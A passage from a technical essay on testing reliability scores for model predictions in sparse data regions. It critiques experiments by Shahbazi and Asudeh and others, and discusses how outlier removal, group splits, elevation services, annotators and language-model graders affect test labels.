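Part of the reason is the formulas for the two outcomes. TARNet predicts the outcomes separately from shared layers, which suits formulas built on the same coefficients β. Causal forest directly estimates the difference between the outcomes, which is a complicated function here because only one of the formulas is exponential. Curth and van der Schaar then added μ₀ to the treated outcome, which simplified the effect to xβ − ω. The infants and their features stayed the same, but nearly all the relative results reversed, and causal forest was best throughout.

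The original formula was not meant to describe real infants. A longer paper on the same benchmark, *Really Doing Great at Estimating CATE?*, argues more generally that such datasets may not reflect the properties of real data. Even when all the inputs are real, the test can still favour whichever method resembles the simulator.

Researchers still use simulated outcomes because they lack a better source of true effects. *SurvHTE-Bench* (2026) combines patient features from an HIV trial and an intensive-care database with simulated treatments and survival times, because purely synthetic patients may be unrealistic. *Real vs. Semi-Simulated* (2026) aims to measure the gap between results on such benchmarks and the criteria available in real use. *Do Contemporary Causal Inference Models Capture Real-World Heterogeneity?* (2024) compares 16 methods using a statistical criterion that needs no simulated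 outcomes, and uses simulated ones only to check whether the criterion ranks methods correctly. This seems sensible, because an unrealistic simulator could then make the check misleading but wouldn't determine the comparison itself.

A test of strongRU and weakRU could easily have the same bias. Suppose the oracle labels each query point by a majority vote of its nearest training examples. Pu, the disagreement part of both scores, measures how close such a vote is. Where the vote is close, the oracle's label is nearly arbitrary and the model will often disagree with it, so Pu will appear to predict errors very well. An oracle that extrapolates just as the tested model does would make Po, the isolation part, look useless. As with written rules, a tester should vary the oracle and report each result separately. If the scores do well only when the oracle is a vote among neighbours, their success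 is probably due to the choice of oracle.

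## Sub-sampling a large labelled dataset

Whether a region is sparse depends on the training set, so a tester can create a sparse region by leaving records out. If 1% of a dataset of 50,000 records are unusual, the tester has 500 unusual records with real labels. The tester fits the model to a smaller, denser part of the data and then tests it on the unusual records. The training data contains few similar records, but the tester already has the true labels and does not need a rule or an oracle to supply them.

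### Outliers in the test set only

Shahbazi and Asudeh tried this on 21,614 house sales in King County, which includes Seattle, from May 2014 to May 2015. The model predicts the price from 18 attributes, such as floor area and the number of bedrooms. They drew 30 samples of 10,000 sales and treated each sample as a separate dataset. They set aside each sample's outliers, split the remaining sales into a training set and a test set, and added the outliers to the test set.

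To find the outliers they used the Local Outlier Factor (LOF), which compares the density around a record with the density around its neighbours. Let N(p) be the k nearest neighbours of a record p, and let ρ(o) be the neighbourhood radius of one of them, o. The distance from p to o counts as at least ρ(o), so that a few very close pairs can't dominate the result. The local density ℓ is the inverse of the average distance, and LOF is the average ratio of the neighbours' densities to the record's own:

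$$\ell(p)=\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N(p)}\max\{\rho(o),\,d(p,o)\}\right]^{-1},\qquad \text{LOF}(p)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N(p)}\frac{\ell(o)}{\ell(p)}.$$

A local outlier factor (LOF) near 1 means that a record is about as isolated as its neighbours. If a house is 0.5 from each of its neighbours, and they are only about 0.1 from theirs, its LOF is about 5. A house 2 from its neighbours has an LOF of about 1 if they are just as far from their own. LOF therefore tends to pick out stray records near dense groups and leave broad, evenly sparse regions in the training set.

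Shahbazi and Asudeh don't give the LOF cutoff or the share of sales they removed. If they removed 10%, each sample had 1,000 outliers and 9,000 other sales. Combining the outliers with a fifth of the other sales would give a test set of 2,800 records, 36% of them outliers. A random test set of 2,000 would contain about 200 outliers, or 10%.

### The other datasets

They used the same general approach on four more datasets and a plain random split on a fifth.

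| Dataset | Records | What the model predicts | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| House sales | 21,614 | price | ordinary records plus outliers |
| Diamonds | 53,941 | price | ordinary records plus outliers |
| Adult | 32,561 | income above $50,000 | ordinary records plus outliers |
| Newsgroup articles | 72,309 | real or simulated cars and aircraft | ordinary records plus outliers |
| Handwritten digits | 6,000 | 4 or 9 | ordinary records plus outliers |
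| Credit cards | 30,000 | default on payment | random |

For diamonds, Adult, the articles and the digits, they say only that the approach was similar to the one for house sales. It can't have been identical for the digits, since 6,000 records are too few for a sample of 10,000. The default sizes they list suggest that the Adult, article and digit experiments each used the whole of their dataset.

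Which points count as outliers also depends on how the distance calculation treats each feature. Continuous features were scaled from 0 to 1, and each category got its own column of zeros and ones. Two people with different occupations are therefore √2 apart on that attribute alone, while the largest possible difference in age is 1. Eight of Adult's 14 attributes are categorical, so its outliers may mostly be people with an unusual combination of categories.

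They drew 15,000 clients at random from a Taiwanese bank's credit card data, trained on 5,000 and tested on the other 10,000, and repeated this 30 times. They describe the test set as a substitute for a uniform sample of the query space, but a random split can't really provide one, because only about two of the 10,000 test clients should be more isolated than every training client. The experiment is a fair test of whether errors become more common towards the edge of the data, but it includes almost no test clients beyond that edge.

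Predictions got worse as strongRU and weakRU rose on all six datasets, including the three whose correlations are given earlier. Shahbazi and Asudeh report similar results for five types of classifier on the credit card data and three types of regression model on house sales. They also used neural networks with several hidden layers for Adult and diamonds.

### What removing the outliers changes

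Shahbazi and Asudeh concede that their procedure removes records from regions that already had few, and that this may make the model worse there. Removing these records also changes the scores. For example, a tester might start with 10,000 training examples from the first section's two-feature bell curve and remove the outermost tenth, which lies more than 2.15 from the centre. The table gives Po, the isolation part of both scores, at the default settings.

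| Distance from centre | Po with the outliers in training | Po after their removal |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 2.0 | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| 2.3 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 3.0 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

A record at distance 3 loses its nearest neighbours, which were also outliers, so its neighbourhood radius grows from about 0.4 to nearly 1. Almost every removed record then has the maximum Po of 0.84, so Po can separate removed records from ordinary ones but not mildly unusual records from extreme ones. The ordinary record at distance 2 also looks much more suspect than before, because the score is still calculated as if 10% of the training examples were outliers, though the tester has just removed them.

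To find out whether removing the outliers mattered, Shahbazi and Asudeh tried another design on house sales, diamonds, Adult and the credit card data. They drew two random sets from each dataset, trained on the first with its outliers left in, and took the test outliers from the second. Predictions again got worse as the scores rose, and Shahbazi and Asudeh conclude that the removal had made little difference.

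This design is closer to real use, because a real training set may contain outliers. Its results are also good evidence that the original result did not come entirely from removing outliers. But they are given as charts, without a direct comparison of error rates, and two charts that slope the same way can show very different amounts of error.

A tester could measure the effect of removing outliers by training two models on the same number of records, one with outliers included and one without, and testing both on the same withheld outliers. Suppose the typical error on withheld mansions is $300,000 for the model trained without mansions and $280,000 for the model trained with several hundred. Then lack of data accounts for only $20,000 of the error, and most of the rest is probably due to mansions being hard to price. A tester can't make this comparison when the data are really missing,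 which is a strong reason to create the scarcity artificially.

### How much of the result is built in

LOF and Po both depend on distances to the nearest neighbours, so the records that LOF picks out will usually have a high Po. But LOF doesn't use the labels, and the model can still predict a record with unusual features correctly, so any higher error rate among the outliers is a finding about the model and the data.

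The house price charts have a more serious overlap, because the model they show is a k-nearest-neighbour regressor. It predicts the average price of the nearest training examples. Suppose the prices around a query point have variance v and no trend. The model's expected squared error is then

$$v\left(1+\frac{1}{k}\right),$$

while the neighbours' residual sum of squares, which determines Pu, has an expected value of (k − 1)v. With k = 10, these are 1.1v and 9v. Both increase with v, in dense regions as well as sparse ones, so the error would rise with Pu even if sparsity had no effect at all. Shahbazi and Asudeh found similar results with a linear model and a decision tree, which don't make predictions from the same neighbours. However, noisy prices increase every model's error, so this mainly supports Pu and says little about Po.

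Another of their experiments bears on whether the overlap between LOF and Po inflated the original result. They replaced the neighbourhood radius in Po with LOF itself and repeated the test on Adult. If the overlap had inflated the result, using LOF for both jobs should have made it look even better, but the charts were almost identical. They were also almost identical with ECOD, an outlier detector based on how extreme each feature's value is rather than on distances between records.

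Shahbazi and Asudeh take this as evidence that the scores work with any reasonable outlier detector. That may be right, but a tester would see the same result if Pu accounted for nearly all of the scores' performance and Po could be almost anything. Plotting error against Po for people in the Adult dataset whose neighbours all agree would help to decide between these explanations.

Some outliers are mistakes in the records. If a clerk enters 30 bedrooms instead of 3, LOF will probably pick out the sale, Po will be high, and the model will probably get the price wrong. The warning is useful, but the sale doesn't show how well the model prices very large houses. Someone should check the withheld outliers by hand before drawing conclusions about rare cases from them.

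### Thirty samples of the same houses

The 30 samples of house sales are much less evidence than 30 separate datasets would be. Two random samples of 10,000 from 21,614 sales share

$$\frac{10{,}000^2}{21{,}614}\approx 4{,}630$$

sales on average, nearly half of each sample. A particular mansion appears in about 14 of the 30. For a simple average, the results from two such samples have a correlation of 10,000/21,614, or 0.46. By the formula for clustered samples that the section on synthetic labels used, the 30 samples are worth 30/(1 + 29 × 0.46), or about 2.1 independent ones. Further repeats can't raise this above 2.2, because the dataset contains only 2.2 samples' worth of sales.

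The credit card samples overlap slightly more, and 30 of them give as much information as 1.9 independent samples. The road network data have 434,874 records, so two samples of 10,000 share only about 230 records, and 30 samples give as much information as about 18 independent ones. Repeating the experiment shows whether one lucky split produced the result. But a tester who divided the standard deviation of the 30 house price results by √30 would get a standard error about five times too small.

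A large dataset also doesn't extend very far into the sparse regions, as the earlier calculation for learned oracles showed. If the tester moves the outermost tenth of 10,000 examples from the two-feature bell curve into the test set, the test set gains about 110 examples beyond distance 3 but only three beyond distance 4, and the corners of the query space stay as empty as before.

In effect, the tester has moved the edge of the training data inwards. Errors just outside this artificial edge are evidence about the real edge only if the labels follow much the same pattern outside both. The tester can partly check this by moving the edge in steps, for example by withholding the outermost 40%, then 20%, then 10% of the data, and measuring the error rate at the same relative distance outside each edge. If the rate stays about the same, the tester can reasonably expect a similar rate a short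 way outside the full dataset. If it rises as the edge moves outwards, the tester should expect an even higher rate outside the real edge.

### Splits by group, density, place and time

The tester can withhold a whole group of similar records instead of scattered outliers. This should leave a larger gap, since the records most similar to each withheld record are also withheld. But a group that is nominally new to the model can still be very close to the training data.

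*Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (Li, Rubungo and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 700 tests of this kind on three databases, the largest with about a million entries. The models predict a material's formation energy, the energy change when it forms from its elements. Each test withheld all the materials that shared a property, such as a chemical element, a row or column of the periodic table, or a type of crystal symmetry.

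Most of these tests were easy. On one database, a graph neural network reached an R² above 0.95 in 85% of the tests that withheld a single element, and simple boosted trees did so in 68%. To find out why, Li and colleagues mapped the materials' features to two dimensions and estimated the density of training examples around each test material. They counted a material as inside the training domain if this density was above a fixed threshold.

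| Withheld materials | Share inside the training domain | How well the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Five or more elements | 92% | smaller errors than on a random test set |
| Any element in the fifth row | 93% | well overall |
| Magnesium | 76% | much worse outside the domain than inside |
| Oxygen | 13% | R² above 0.9 inside, near 0 outside |
| Hydrogen | 13% | R² of 0.8 inside |

Splits by crystal symmetry were even easier. A slight distortion can turn a cubic crystal into one with a different symmetry, so a training set without cubic crystals still contains near copies of them. On the same database, the graph network had an R² above 0.95 in every test that withheld a space group, the finest of the three symmetry classifications used.

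The mixture within a group is useful for testing a reliability score. A good score would flag the quarter of magnesium compounds that are remote, whereas flagging all of them would mostly raise false alarms. In the fifth-row test, the average error tended to fall as density rose, but density did not track individual errors closely, so the test supports the density criterion as a statement about averages. The result also depends on the features used to measure density. For the graph network, Li and colleagues used features that the network had learned, and a plain distance between chemical formulas might have divided the materials differently.

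The hydrogen test shows a limit of using isolation as a warning sign. When Li and colleagues increased the number of training examples without hydrogen from 10,000 to a million, the average error on hydrogen compounds grew about fivefold, as the model learned more about materials that follow a different pattern. Adding examples can only shorten the distance from a hydrogen compound to its k-th nearest neighbour or leave it unchanged, so the predictions would have looked safer judged by the raw neighbourhood radius. Po uses the radius's rank, which could still rise because the training examples' own radii also shrink.

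Because Li and colleagues still had the withheld labels, they could also investigate what caused the errors. They trained another model to predict the first model's errors on the whole database, including the withheld element, and examined which features it used to correct them. For hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen, these features mainly described chemical composition rather than crystal structure. The errors were also quite regular. The graph network overestimated the energies of hydrogen compounds, but its predictions still had a correlation of 0.7 with the true values. They could therefore have been of some use to someone who only wanted to rank candidate materials.

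A tester can also define the groups with a clustering algorithm, or withhold the records with the lowest density. Both methods produce remote test records more dependably than grouping by chemical element or symmetry class. But like LOF, they rely on distances between records, so they share its problem, and the density split shares it most.

Splits by time and place avoid this, because a date or an address is not a measure of isolation. They also imitate real use, where a company trains a model this year and uses it to make predictions next year. Li and colleagues cite earlier findings that models trained on one version of a materials database do poorly even on another version of it. But such a split can change the rule as well as the inputs. If all house prices rise by 10% in a year, a model trained on the old prices will be wrong about even the most ordinary houses, and a density score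 will not reveal the error. This is a limitation of the score, but it is unrelated to sparse regions. A tester could separate the two effects by first correcting the predictions for the general rise and then checking whether the remaining errors are larger for isolated houses.

The most informative of these tests probably splits the data without using distances and reports results separately for isolated and ordinary records in the withheld group. The number of groups then matters more than the number of records, because ten thousand withheld oxides still provide only one test of a model trained without oxygen compounds.

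### Withheld labels and missing labels

In all these designs, the tester hides labels that somebody has already collected. When labels are really missing, the reason may be related to what they would have been.

A bank learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. Suppose it approves one in five applicants with unusual profiles, after a loan officer has read documents that aren't in the dataset. Of these applicants, 90% of those approved repay, but only 60% of those refused would have. A model that predicts repayment for all of them is wrong for 10% of the withheld cases, which all come from approved applicants, but for 34% of all unusual applicants. Withholding more approved applicants would only confirm the 10%. If the bank had decided using only features in the dataset, the tester could at least compare refused applicants with any approved applicants who had the same features.

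The same problem arises in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026), which collects the published results of 84 language models on 133 benchmarks, or standard tests. Only 2,604 of the 11,172 possible results were available. The paper's program, BenchPress, predicts the missing results by assuming that a few numbers describe each model and each benchmark. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known results, the median error of the predictions was 4.6 points, mostly on scales from 0 to 100.

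They also built a reliability score for the predictions. It uses how much several prediction methods disagree and how much data in the table supports each prediction, such as the number of known results for the model and for the benchmark. They trained the score on the errors for some hidden results and tested it on others, where the median error was 3.1 points for the most trusted 60% of predictions and 1.8 points for the most trusted 20%.

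Whether it works on missing results is less certain. Zeng and Papailiopoulos point out that popular models and benchmarks are over-represented among the known results, and the hidden results all come from these. Only 7.6% of the original table was filled, and before the test they also dropped models with fewer than 15 known results and benchmarks with fewer than 8. This was sensible for building a predictor, but it removed the sparsest cases.

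One of their experiments simulates scarcity in much the same way as the house price experiment. They took the 23 benchmarks with at least 30 known results, set aside 10 results from each for testing, and showed the program only some of the others.

| Results the program could see | Median error (points) | Width of the 80% interval (points) | Intervals that contained the true result |
|---|---|---|---|
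| 5 | 5.8 | 32 | 80% |
| 10 | 5.0 | 25 | 80% |
| 20 | 4.7 | 23 | 80% |

The intervals widened when data were short and still contained the true result about 80% of the time, as they should. But a popular benchmark with most of its results hidden differs from an unpopular one. Developers may ignore a benchmark because it measures something unusual or its scoring is faulty, and either would make its results harder to predict. Developers also choose which results to publish. If they tend to leave out disappointing ones, the missing results will be lower than the program predicts, and no test on published results can reveal this.

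Zeng and Papailiopoulos ran a stricter test by time, but only of the predictions, not the reliability score. For each of 27 models, the program learned from models released earlier and used a few of the new model's results to predict the others. The median error was 4.8 points with five results given and 2.6 with ten. These figures understate the prediction error because they count the given results as predictions with no error. Grok 3 Beta, for example, has 21 known results. With ten given, ten of the 21 errors are zero by definition, so the median is the smallest of the 11 real errors, which the table gives as 0.5 points. For a typical model with 34 known results and five given, the median falls at about the 43rd percentile of the real errors.

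The most direct way to test predictions of missing labels is to save the predictions and wait for the labels to appear. Zeng and Papailiopoulos made their predictions from a table dated May 2026 and have since published a larger one from August. The new table may include some results that were missing in May, and comparing these with the May predictions would test both the program and its reliability score on labels that were actually missing. They instead repeated the random hiding on the new table. The comparison would cover only results that somebody later chose to publish, but it would be closer to the real problem than random hiding is. Waiting doesn't help the bank, which can learn how the refused applicants would have behaved only by lending to some of them and accepting the losses.

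## Labels from an outside service

An outside label service is a third party, such as an elevation database, an annotation firm, a commercial image classifier or a language model, that supplies labels for query points the tester chooses. It can usually label any input in the query space, so the tester isn't limited to cases that somebody already recorded, as with withheld records. The tester also doesn't have to write a rule or train an oracle. However, the tester doesn't control how the labels are produced, and the provider may not explain it.

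Elevation is close to the best case for this approach because every place on land has an altitude, several organisations have measured most of the world, and a lookup costs a fraction of a cent. It is also the only subject for which Shahbazi and Asudeh found a suitable service.

### Road altitudes in North Jutland

Their road network dataset lists 434,874 points on roads in North Jutland, Denmark. Each record has a latitude, a longitude and an altitude, and the model predicts the altitude from the other two. Shahbazi and Asudeh envision a mapping application that needs the altitude of the land at any point, on or off a road.

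They drew 30 samples of 10,000 records and trained a model on each. For the test, they spread 6,400 points uniformly over a square, converted them to coordinates in the region, and looked up each altitude with Open-Elevation, a public elevation service. The squared error rose with both scores, as the correlations given earlier show. The charts are again for a k-nearest-neighbour regressor. As on Adult, the charts hardly changed when LOF or ECOD replaced the neighbourhood radius in Po.

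This is their only experiment that combines real training data with a uniform sample of the query space, so it comes closest to the full evaluation they wanted. However, they describe only one sample of 6,400 points, so all 30 repeats apparently used the same test labels. Averaging over the repeats therefore would not reduce the effect of mistakes in those labels, which would be the same every time.

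### Laser altitudes and radar altitudes

The altitudes in the training data come from an aerial laser scan with at least one point per square metre. Kaul, Yang and Jensen (2013) describe the method in *Building Accurate 3D Spatial Networks to Enable Next Generation Intelligent Transportation Systems*. They started with a flat road map from OpenStreetMap and selected the laser points on the ground near each road, excluding those on vegetation, water or buildings. They then joined these points into a surface of small triangles and read the road's height off that surface.

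The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *3D Road Network (North Jutland, Denmark)* (2013) lists its altitudes as accurate to within 20 cm. Kaul and colleagues checked them against a more detailed surface built from the same scan, so this figure measures how much accuracy their shortcut loses, not how well the laser matched the ground. The difference hardly matters here, because the altitudes in the test set are much rougher.

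Open-Elevation takes its altitudes from the Shuttle Radar Topography Mission (SRTM), which mapped most of the world's land from space. The original grid has a point roughly every 30 m. The service currently offers everyone a version with points 250 m apart and offers paying users a 90 m version. Shahbazi and Asudeh don't say which elevation data they used or when they made their requests. Their labels probably came from a 250 m SRTM grid, but the evidence for this is weak. The documentation for a modified copy of the service's code, *open elevation*, mentions a script for downloading SRTM data at that spacing.

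*A Global Assessment of the SRTM Performance* (Rodriguez, 2006) compares the radar heights with an extensive set of ground measurements. For Eurasia, 90% of the absolute height errors in the original data were within 6.2 m. A 250 m grid is probably less accurate on uneven ground, since a road cutting 30 m wide and 6 m deep would barely change its heights. The format of the answers doesn't reflect these errors. Open-Elevation's own example gives the altitude of a point in Porto as 86.457779 m, which is written to a thousandth of a millimetre.

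So the model learned from one instrument, and the test compared its predictions with another. Let y be the true altitude of a query point, ŷ the model's prediction and e the error in the service's altitude. If e averages zero and has nothing to do with the model's error, the average squared error in the test is

$$E\big[(\hat y-(y+e))^2\big]=E\big[(\hat y-y)^2\big]+E\big[e^2\big].$$

If the radar errors follow a normal curve, a 90% limit of 6.2 m means a standard deviation of about 3.8 m, so the last term is about 14 square metres. A model that predicted every altitude perfectly would still appear to have a squared error of about 14 square metres.

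Adding the same amount of squared error everywhere would do little harm. The correlation between score and squared error would stay the same, and only the relative rise in error would look smaller. If the extra is 14 square metres, a true rise from 25 to 100 square metres is measured as a rise from 39 to 114, about a threefold increase instead of a fourfold one.

The radar's errors vary from place to place. *Vertical accuracy assessment of freely available global DEMs* (2024) notes that global elevation models often put the ground too high, and that this causes problems for flood modelling in thick vegetation and built-up areas. Forests have few roads, so a label several metres too high there would look like a model error in a sparse region, while the same bias in a town, where there are many roads, would look like a model error in a dense one. Either could happen in North Jutland, and the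 published correlations can't show which effect was larger.

### Query points in the sea

The bigger problem is probably that many query points fell in water. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, the dataset covers a region of 185 by 135 km, or about 25,000 square kilometres, but North Jutland has only about 8,000 square kilometres of land. Even allowing for a strip of neighbouring land inside the rectangle, more than half of the 6,400 points must have been in the sea or the fjords.

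The query points at sea are also the most isolated in the test. A sample of 10,000 road points over 8,000 square kilometres is 1.25 per square kilometre, so if roads were evenly spread, a circle with a radius of 1.6 km anywhere on land would contain about ten of them. Some heaths and forests will have larger gaps, but a query point 20 km offshore has a neighbourhood radius of at least 20 km, and nothing on land comes near that. A test meant to measure the model's performance in sparse regions therefore mostly measures its performance at sea, where an application that maps land altitude doesn't need predictions.

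Then there is the question of what label such a point gets. In the SRTM data, as Open Topo Data, a similar service, explains, sea within the area of a data tile has an elevation of 0 m. Open-Elevation also returns 0 for a place where it has no data at all. A user who includes a dataset setting in the request can tell the two apart, because the response then names the dataset for a real zero and leaves the name empty for a missing one. Without that setting, a gap in the data looks exactly like sea level. (This is how the service works now. It may have been different when Shahbazi and Asudeh used it.)

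For a point at sea, the model's prediction is the average altitude of the nearest roads along the coast. If the label is 0, the squared error is the square of that average. The table illustrates this and the radar errors with invented numbers. In this example, the model's true squared error is 25 square metres everywhere on land. The radar has a random error of 3.8 m on land and also reads 8 m too high in the forest.

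| Query point | Squared error against the true altitude | Squared error against the service |
|---|---|---|
| near a road, open country | 25 | 39 |
| in a forest | 25 | 103 |
| at sea, nearest roads at 3 m | no land to measure | 9 |
| at sea, nearest roads at 20 m | no land to measure | 400 |

The model is equally good at both places on land, but it looks far worse in the forest. At sea, how good it looks depends on the height of the coast. Off a flat shore, it seems better than it is anywhere on land, but off a high shore it seems useless.

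This could even make the squared error rise with Pu at sea, because the label there is always 0. Roads along a flat coast all have altitudes near zero, so the neighbours agree and the squared error is small. Roads along a hilly coast are higher and more varied, so the neighbours disagree and the squared error is large. A user on land would learn nothing from this correlation.

The result with ECOD is odd for a related reason. ECOD considers latitude and longitude separately. A point far out in the bay off the north-west coast shares its latitude with many roads further east and its longitude with many roads further south, so ECOD should rate it as fairly ordinary, although no road is near it. If isolation at sea explained the result, replacing the neighbourhood radius with ECOD should have changed the charts. They were almost identical, which again suggests that Pu accounted for most of the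 result.

The published result may still be right, since errors may well be larger far from roads on land too. But the experiment would be much more convincing without the water points, and the land points didn't need radar labels. The Danish laser scan is publicly available, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, and a tester could use it to find the ground height at each land point, as Kaul and colleagues did for the roads. Their data for North Jutland took up 342 GB, but 6,400 points would need only a tiny part of it.

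A tester could also make a gap on land, as in the previous section, by removing every road record within 10 km of an inland spot before training. An average circle of that size contains about 17,000 of the dataset's records. All of them have laser altitudes, and those near the middle are almost 10 km from the nearest remaining road. This test covers only roads, but it needs no outside service.

### Annotation firms

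An annotation firm pays people to label inputs, usually according to written guidelines. This works if the answer is visible in the input, as when a person marks the cars in a photograph of an unfamiliar street. But an annotator can only predict the label of a generated loan applicant. Shahbazi and Asudeh mention that they had no feasible way to produce true labels for new credit card clients, and paying people to guess would not have helped.

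Even with photographs, people find rare cases harder to label, and these are the cases for which the tester wants to buy labels. Suppose there are two possible labels and each of three annotators independently gets 95% of ordinary images right but only 60% of rare ones. A majority vote is then right for 99% of the ordinary images and 65% of the rare ones. If the firm delivers only the winning label, the labels for both kinds of image look equally trustworthy.

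The individual votes would reveal the problem. In this example, all three annotators agree on 86% of the ordinary images but on only 28% of the rare ones. Discarding the images with split votes removes nearly three quarters of the rare images, and 23% of the remaining rare labels are still wrong. Real annotators are also less independent than those in this example. They read the same guidelines, and if the guidelines don't mention amphibious cars, the annotators may all make the same wrong choice.

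Some rare inputs have no single right answer. This matters for strongRU and weakRU because people may have labelled the training data too. Mixed training labels may mean that annotators couldn't agree, in which case the test set's annotators won't agree on similar inputs either. The model will then often differ from the test label, and Pu will appear to predict its mistakes. A better test would collect perhaps ten votes per input and plot the score against the share of votes that support the model's prediction. Ambiguous images are a particular problem for AURC, as explained earlier.

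### Commercial classifiers

A commercial classifier is a learned oracle, so it has all the weaknesses of learned oracles discussed earlier. Because someone else owns it, the tester usually can't inspect its training data to find out which regions are sparse. The provider can also replace the model without telling anyone or changing the address for requests.

An update to the classifier can change its labels even if its accuracy stays the same. On a yes-or-no question, two versions that are each right 90% of the time can disagree on as many as 20% of inputs. A tester might buy labels for ordinary inputs in March and for inputs in sparse regions in June. If the provider updated the classifier in between, any difference between the regions may be due to the update.

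The documentation for Open-Elevation, an elevation lookup service, shows how easily a set of labels can come from two sources. A request that doesn't specify a dataset uses the finest one available on the user's plan. The free plan allows 1,000 coordinates a month, so 6,400 lookups would take seven months. A tester who used up the first thousand and then bought a plan would get the first thousand labels from the 250 m grid and the rest from the 90 m grid. The responses wouldn't show the change unless the requests had included the dataset setting.

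Two precautions deal with most of the problems caused by updates to the classifier during the test. The tester can send the query points in random order, so that an update affects ordinary and isolated inputs alike, and can send the same few hundred inputs at the beginning and the end. If none of 500 labels has changed, the tester can be 95% confident that the update changed fewer than about 0.6% of labels for such inputs. The 500 should include plenty of isolated inputs, because the provider may well have updated the classifier to improve it on unusual cases.

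Freezing the service is better still. Open-Elevation's code is open source, so a tester can run a private copy on a fixed set of elevation data and publish the details. The owner of a commercial classifier will rarely allow this, and then the labels are the only lasting record.

The test also needs to handle queries that the service refuses. Open-Elevation sends an error code when a user exceeds the allowance or when a dataset is unavailable, and a carelessly written program might record the failure as an altitude of 0 or drop the point. If the points are queried in random order, these failures would at least be unrelated to the terrain. But a classifier that declines to label blurred or unrecognisable images will refuse strange inputs most often, so the sparse part of the test set will consist of the strange inputs that were easy for the classifier to label.

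### Language models as graders

A language model accepts almost any text, costs little and can judge free-form answers, which few other automatic methods can label. The main worry, as with any learned oracle, is that it may share errors with the model under test. Both may have been trained on much the same text, or one may have been trained on the other's output.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions on an obscure subject and gets 20 wrong. If the grader would have given 15 of the same wrong answers, it will probably mark those as correct and catch at most five errors. A reliability score that flagged all 20 would then appear to have raised 15 false alarms. Shared errors seem especially likely on obscure subjects, where the model and the grader may have learned from the same few documents. In that case, the grader would miss most errors in the regions where a density-based score gives its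 warnings.

A tester can't tell from the grader's accuracy alone whether it makes the same mistakes as the model. If each is wrong on 20% of questions and their errors are independent, they should both be wrong on the same question about four times in 100. The tester can count the actual shared errors on questions with known answers. If there are 15 in 100, switching to a grader that makes different mistakes may help more than switching to a more accurate one. A grader from another company is a reasonable first choice, but the tester should count its shared errors too, because it may have been trained on much of the same text.

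The tester also needs to hand-check some isolated inputs on which the model and the grader agree, because the grader marks the model right when both make the same error. Checking only the cases marked wrong, which tend to look more interesting, would miss all of these shared errors.

Grading is easier when the tester supplies a correct answer for comparison, but a tester who has that answer already has the label and needs the grader only to match wordings. Without a correct answer, the grader needs knowledge of the subject, and it may also score an answer higher for something irrelevant, such as its length.

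### Labels that arrive later

Weather stations also supply labels from outside, but a tester can't choose the query point and has to save the forecast and wait for the weather. *Site-specific Deterministic Temperature and Humidity Forecasts with Explainable and Reliable Machine Learning* did this for 11 sites in Australia. Its model corrects a national forecast for each site, learning from nine weeks of data and predicting the tenth. The stations take readings every minute, and the researchers used ten-minute averages from a quality-controlled database. They acknowledge that these averages contain some random error but treat them as the truth, which seems fair for forecasts that are typically wrong by one or two degrees.

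Labels like these avoid several of the problems above. The same instruments supply the labels for training and testing, so differences between instruments can't be mistaken for model error. The thermometer's errors are unrelated to the model's. As long as the station is working, every hour gets a label, even in strange weather.

The tester can't choose the query points. The study's density rule flags a forecast if the most important input lies outside its range in the training data. At some sites, the typical error of the flagged forecasts was twice the average. But flagged forecasts made up only about 0.5% of the data, or about 22 hours per site in six months, and unusual hours tend to cluster, so a dozen flagged hours may come from a single event. In one example, the dew point (a measure of humidity) fell suddenly on 30 March 2023 to values outside the model's training data, and a run of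 forecasts came out too high.

The researchers report in a single sentence, without figures, that other density rules were no better at spotting unreliable forecasts. With so few independent events, a test could easily miss a real difference between two rules, so the result is little more than a reason to try the simple rule first. Collecting 1,000 flagged hours would take about 23 years at one site, or about two years across all 11.

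In the same example, the national forecast that the model was correcting also put the dew point too high that day, so the weather may have been hard to predict by any method. On another day, the warning system flagged the model's minimum temperature even though it was closer to the truth than the national forecast, so a user who responded by going back to the national forecast would have done worse.

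What counts as sparse also changes while a tester waits for labels, because the model learns from a new nine-week window every week. A dew point that is out of range in March may be ordinary by May. The tester therefore has to save the training data, or at least the scores, with each prediction. Recomputing the scores later from newer data would test a different warning from the one the user received.

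### What to record and check

- Record where the labels come from, down to the instrument, the dataset or the people. "Open-Elevation" is not enough, because the same service offers grids of different resolution.
- Record the version of the data or model, and every setting in the request. For annotators this means the guidelines, and for a language model the full prompt.
- Store the date of each request with its label, and send the requests in random order.
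- Find out where the service has no data and what it returns there. Count how many query points fall in such places, or in places where the question makes no sense, like the altitude of land at sea.
- Count refusals and failed requests separately for each range of the reliability score, and never store them as ordinary values.
- Send some inputs whose labels are already known, and include as many isolated ones as possible. For the road data, 400 road points would have been enough to measure the typical gap between radar and laser altitudes to within about 7%. A second service is a useful further check. OpenTopography, for example, can return the altitude of one coordinate from several elevation datasets. But two of those it offers, SRTM and NASADEM, come from the same radar mission, so agreement between them says little about whether either is right.

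## How wrong labels distort the result, and how trusted labels correct it

Every source of labels produces some mistakes, except a rule that the tester wrote. The effect of these mistakes on a test depends on how common they are, where they occur and whether the model makes the same ones. The tester can measure this effect and remove much of it by using a small set of trusted labels, which they have checked by the best method available.

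### Yes-or-no labels

Suppose a model is wrong on a share e of the inputs in some group, and the test labels are wrong on a share q. With only two possible labels, the test records an error if either the prediction or the label is wrong, but not if both are, because two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question agree. If the two kinds of mistake are independent, the measured error rate is

$$m=e(1-q)+(1-e)q=e+q(1-2e).$$

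The table shows three invented cases in which a tester compares predictions with low reliability scores to predictions with high ones. A high score is a warning, as it is with strongRU.

| Label mistakes | True error, low scores | True error, high scores | Measured error, low scores | Measured error, high scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% everywhere, independent of the model's | 5% | 40% | 14% | 42% |
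| 20% among high scores only, independent of the model's | 5% | 5% | 5% | 23% |
| half of the model's own mistakes, among high scores only | 5% | 40% | 5% | 20% |

In the first case, a good score looks weaker than it is. The gap between the groups is multiplied by 1 − 2q, so it shrinks from 35 points to 28, and high-scoring predictions appear three times as risky as the others instead of eight times. But they still appear riskier, as they would for any q below 50%.

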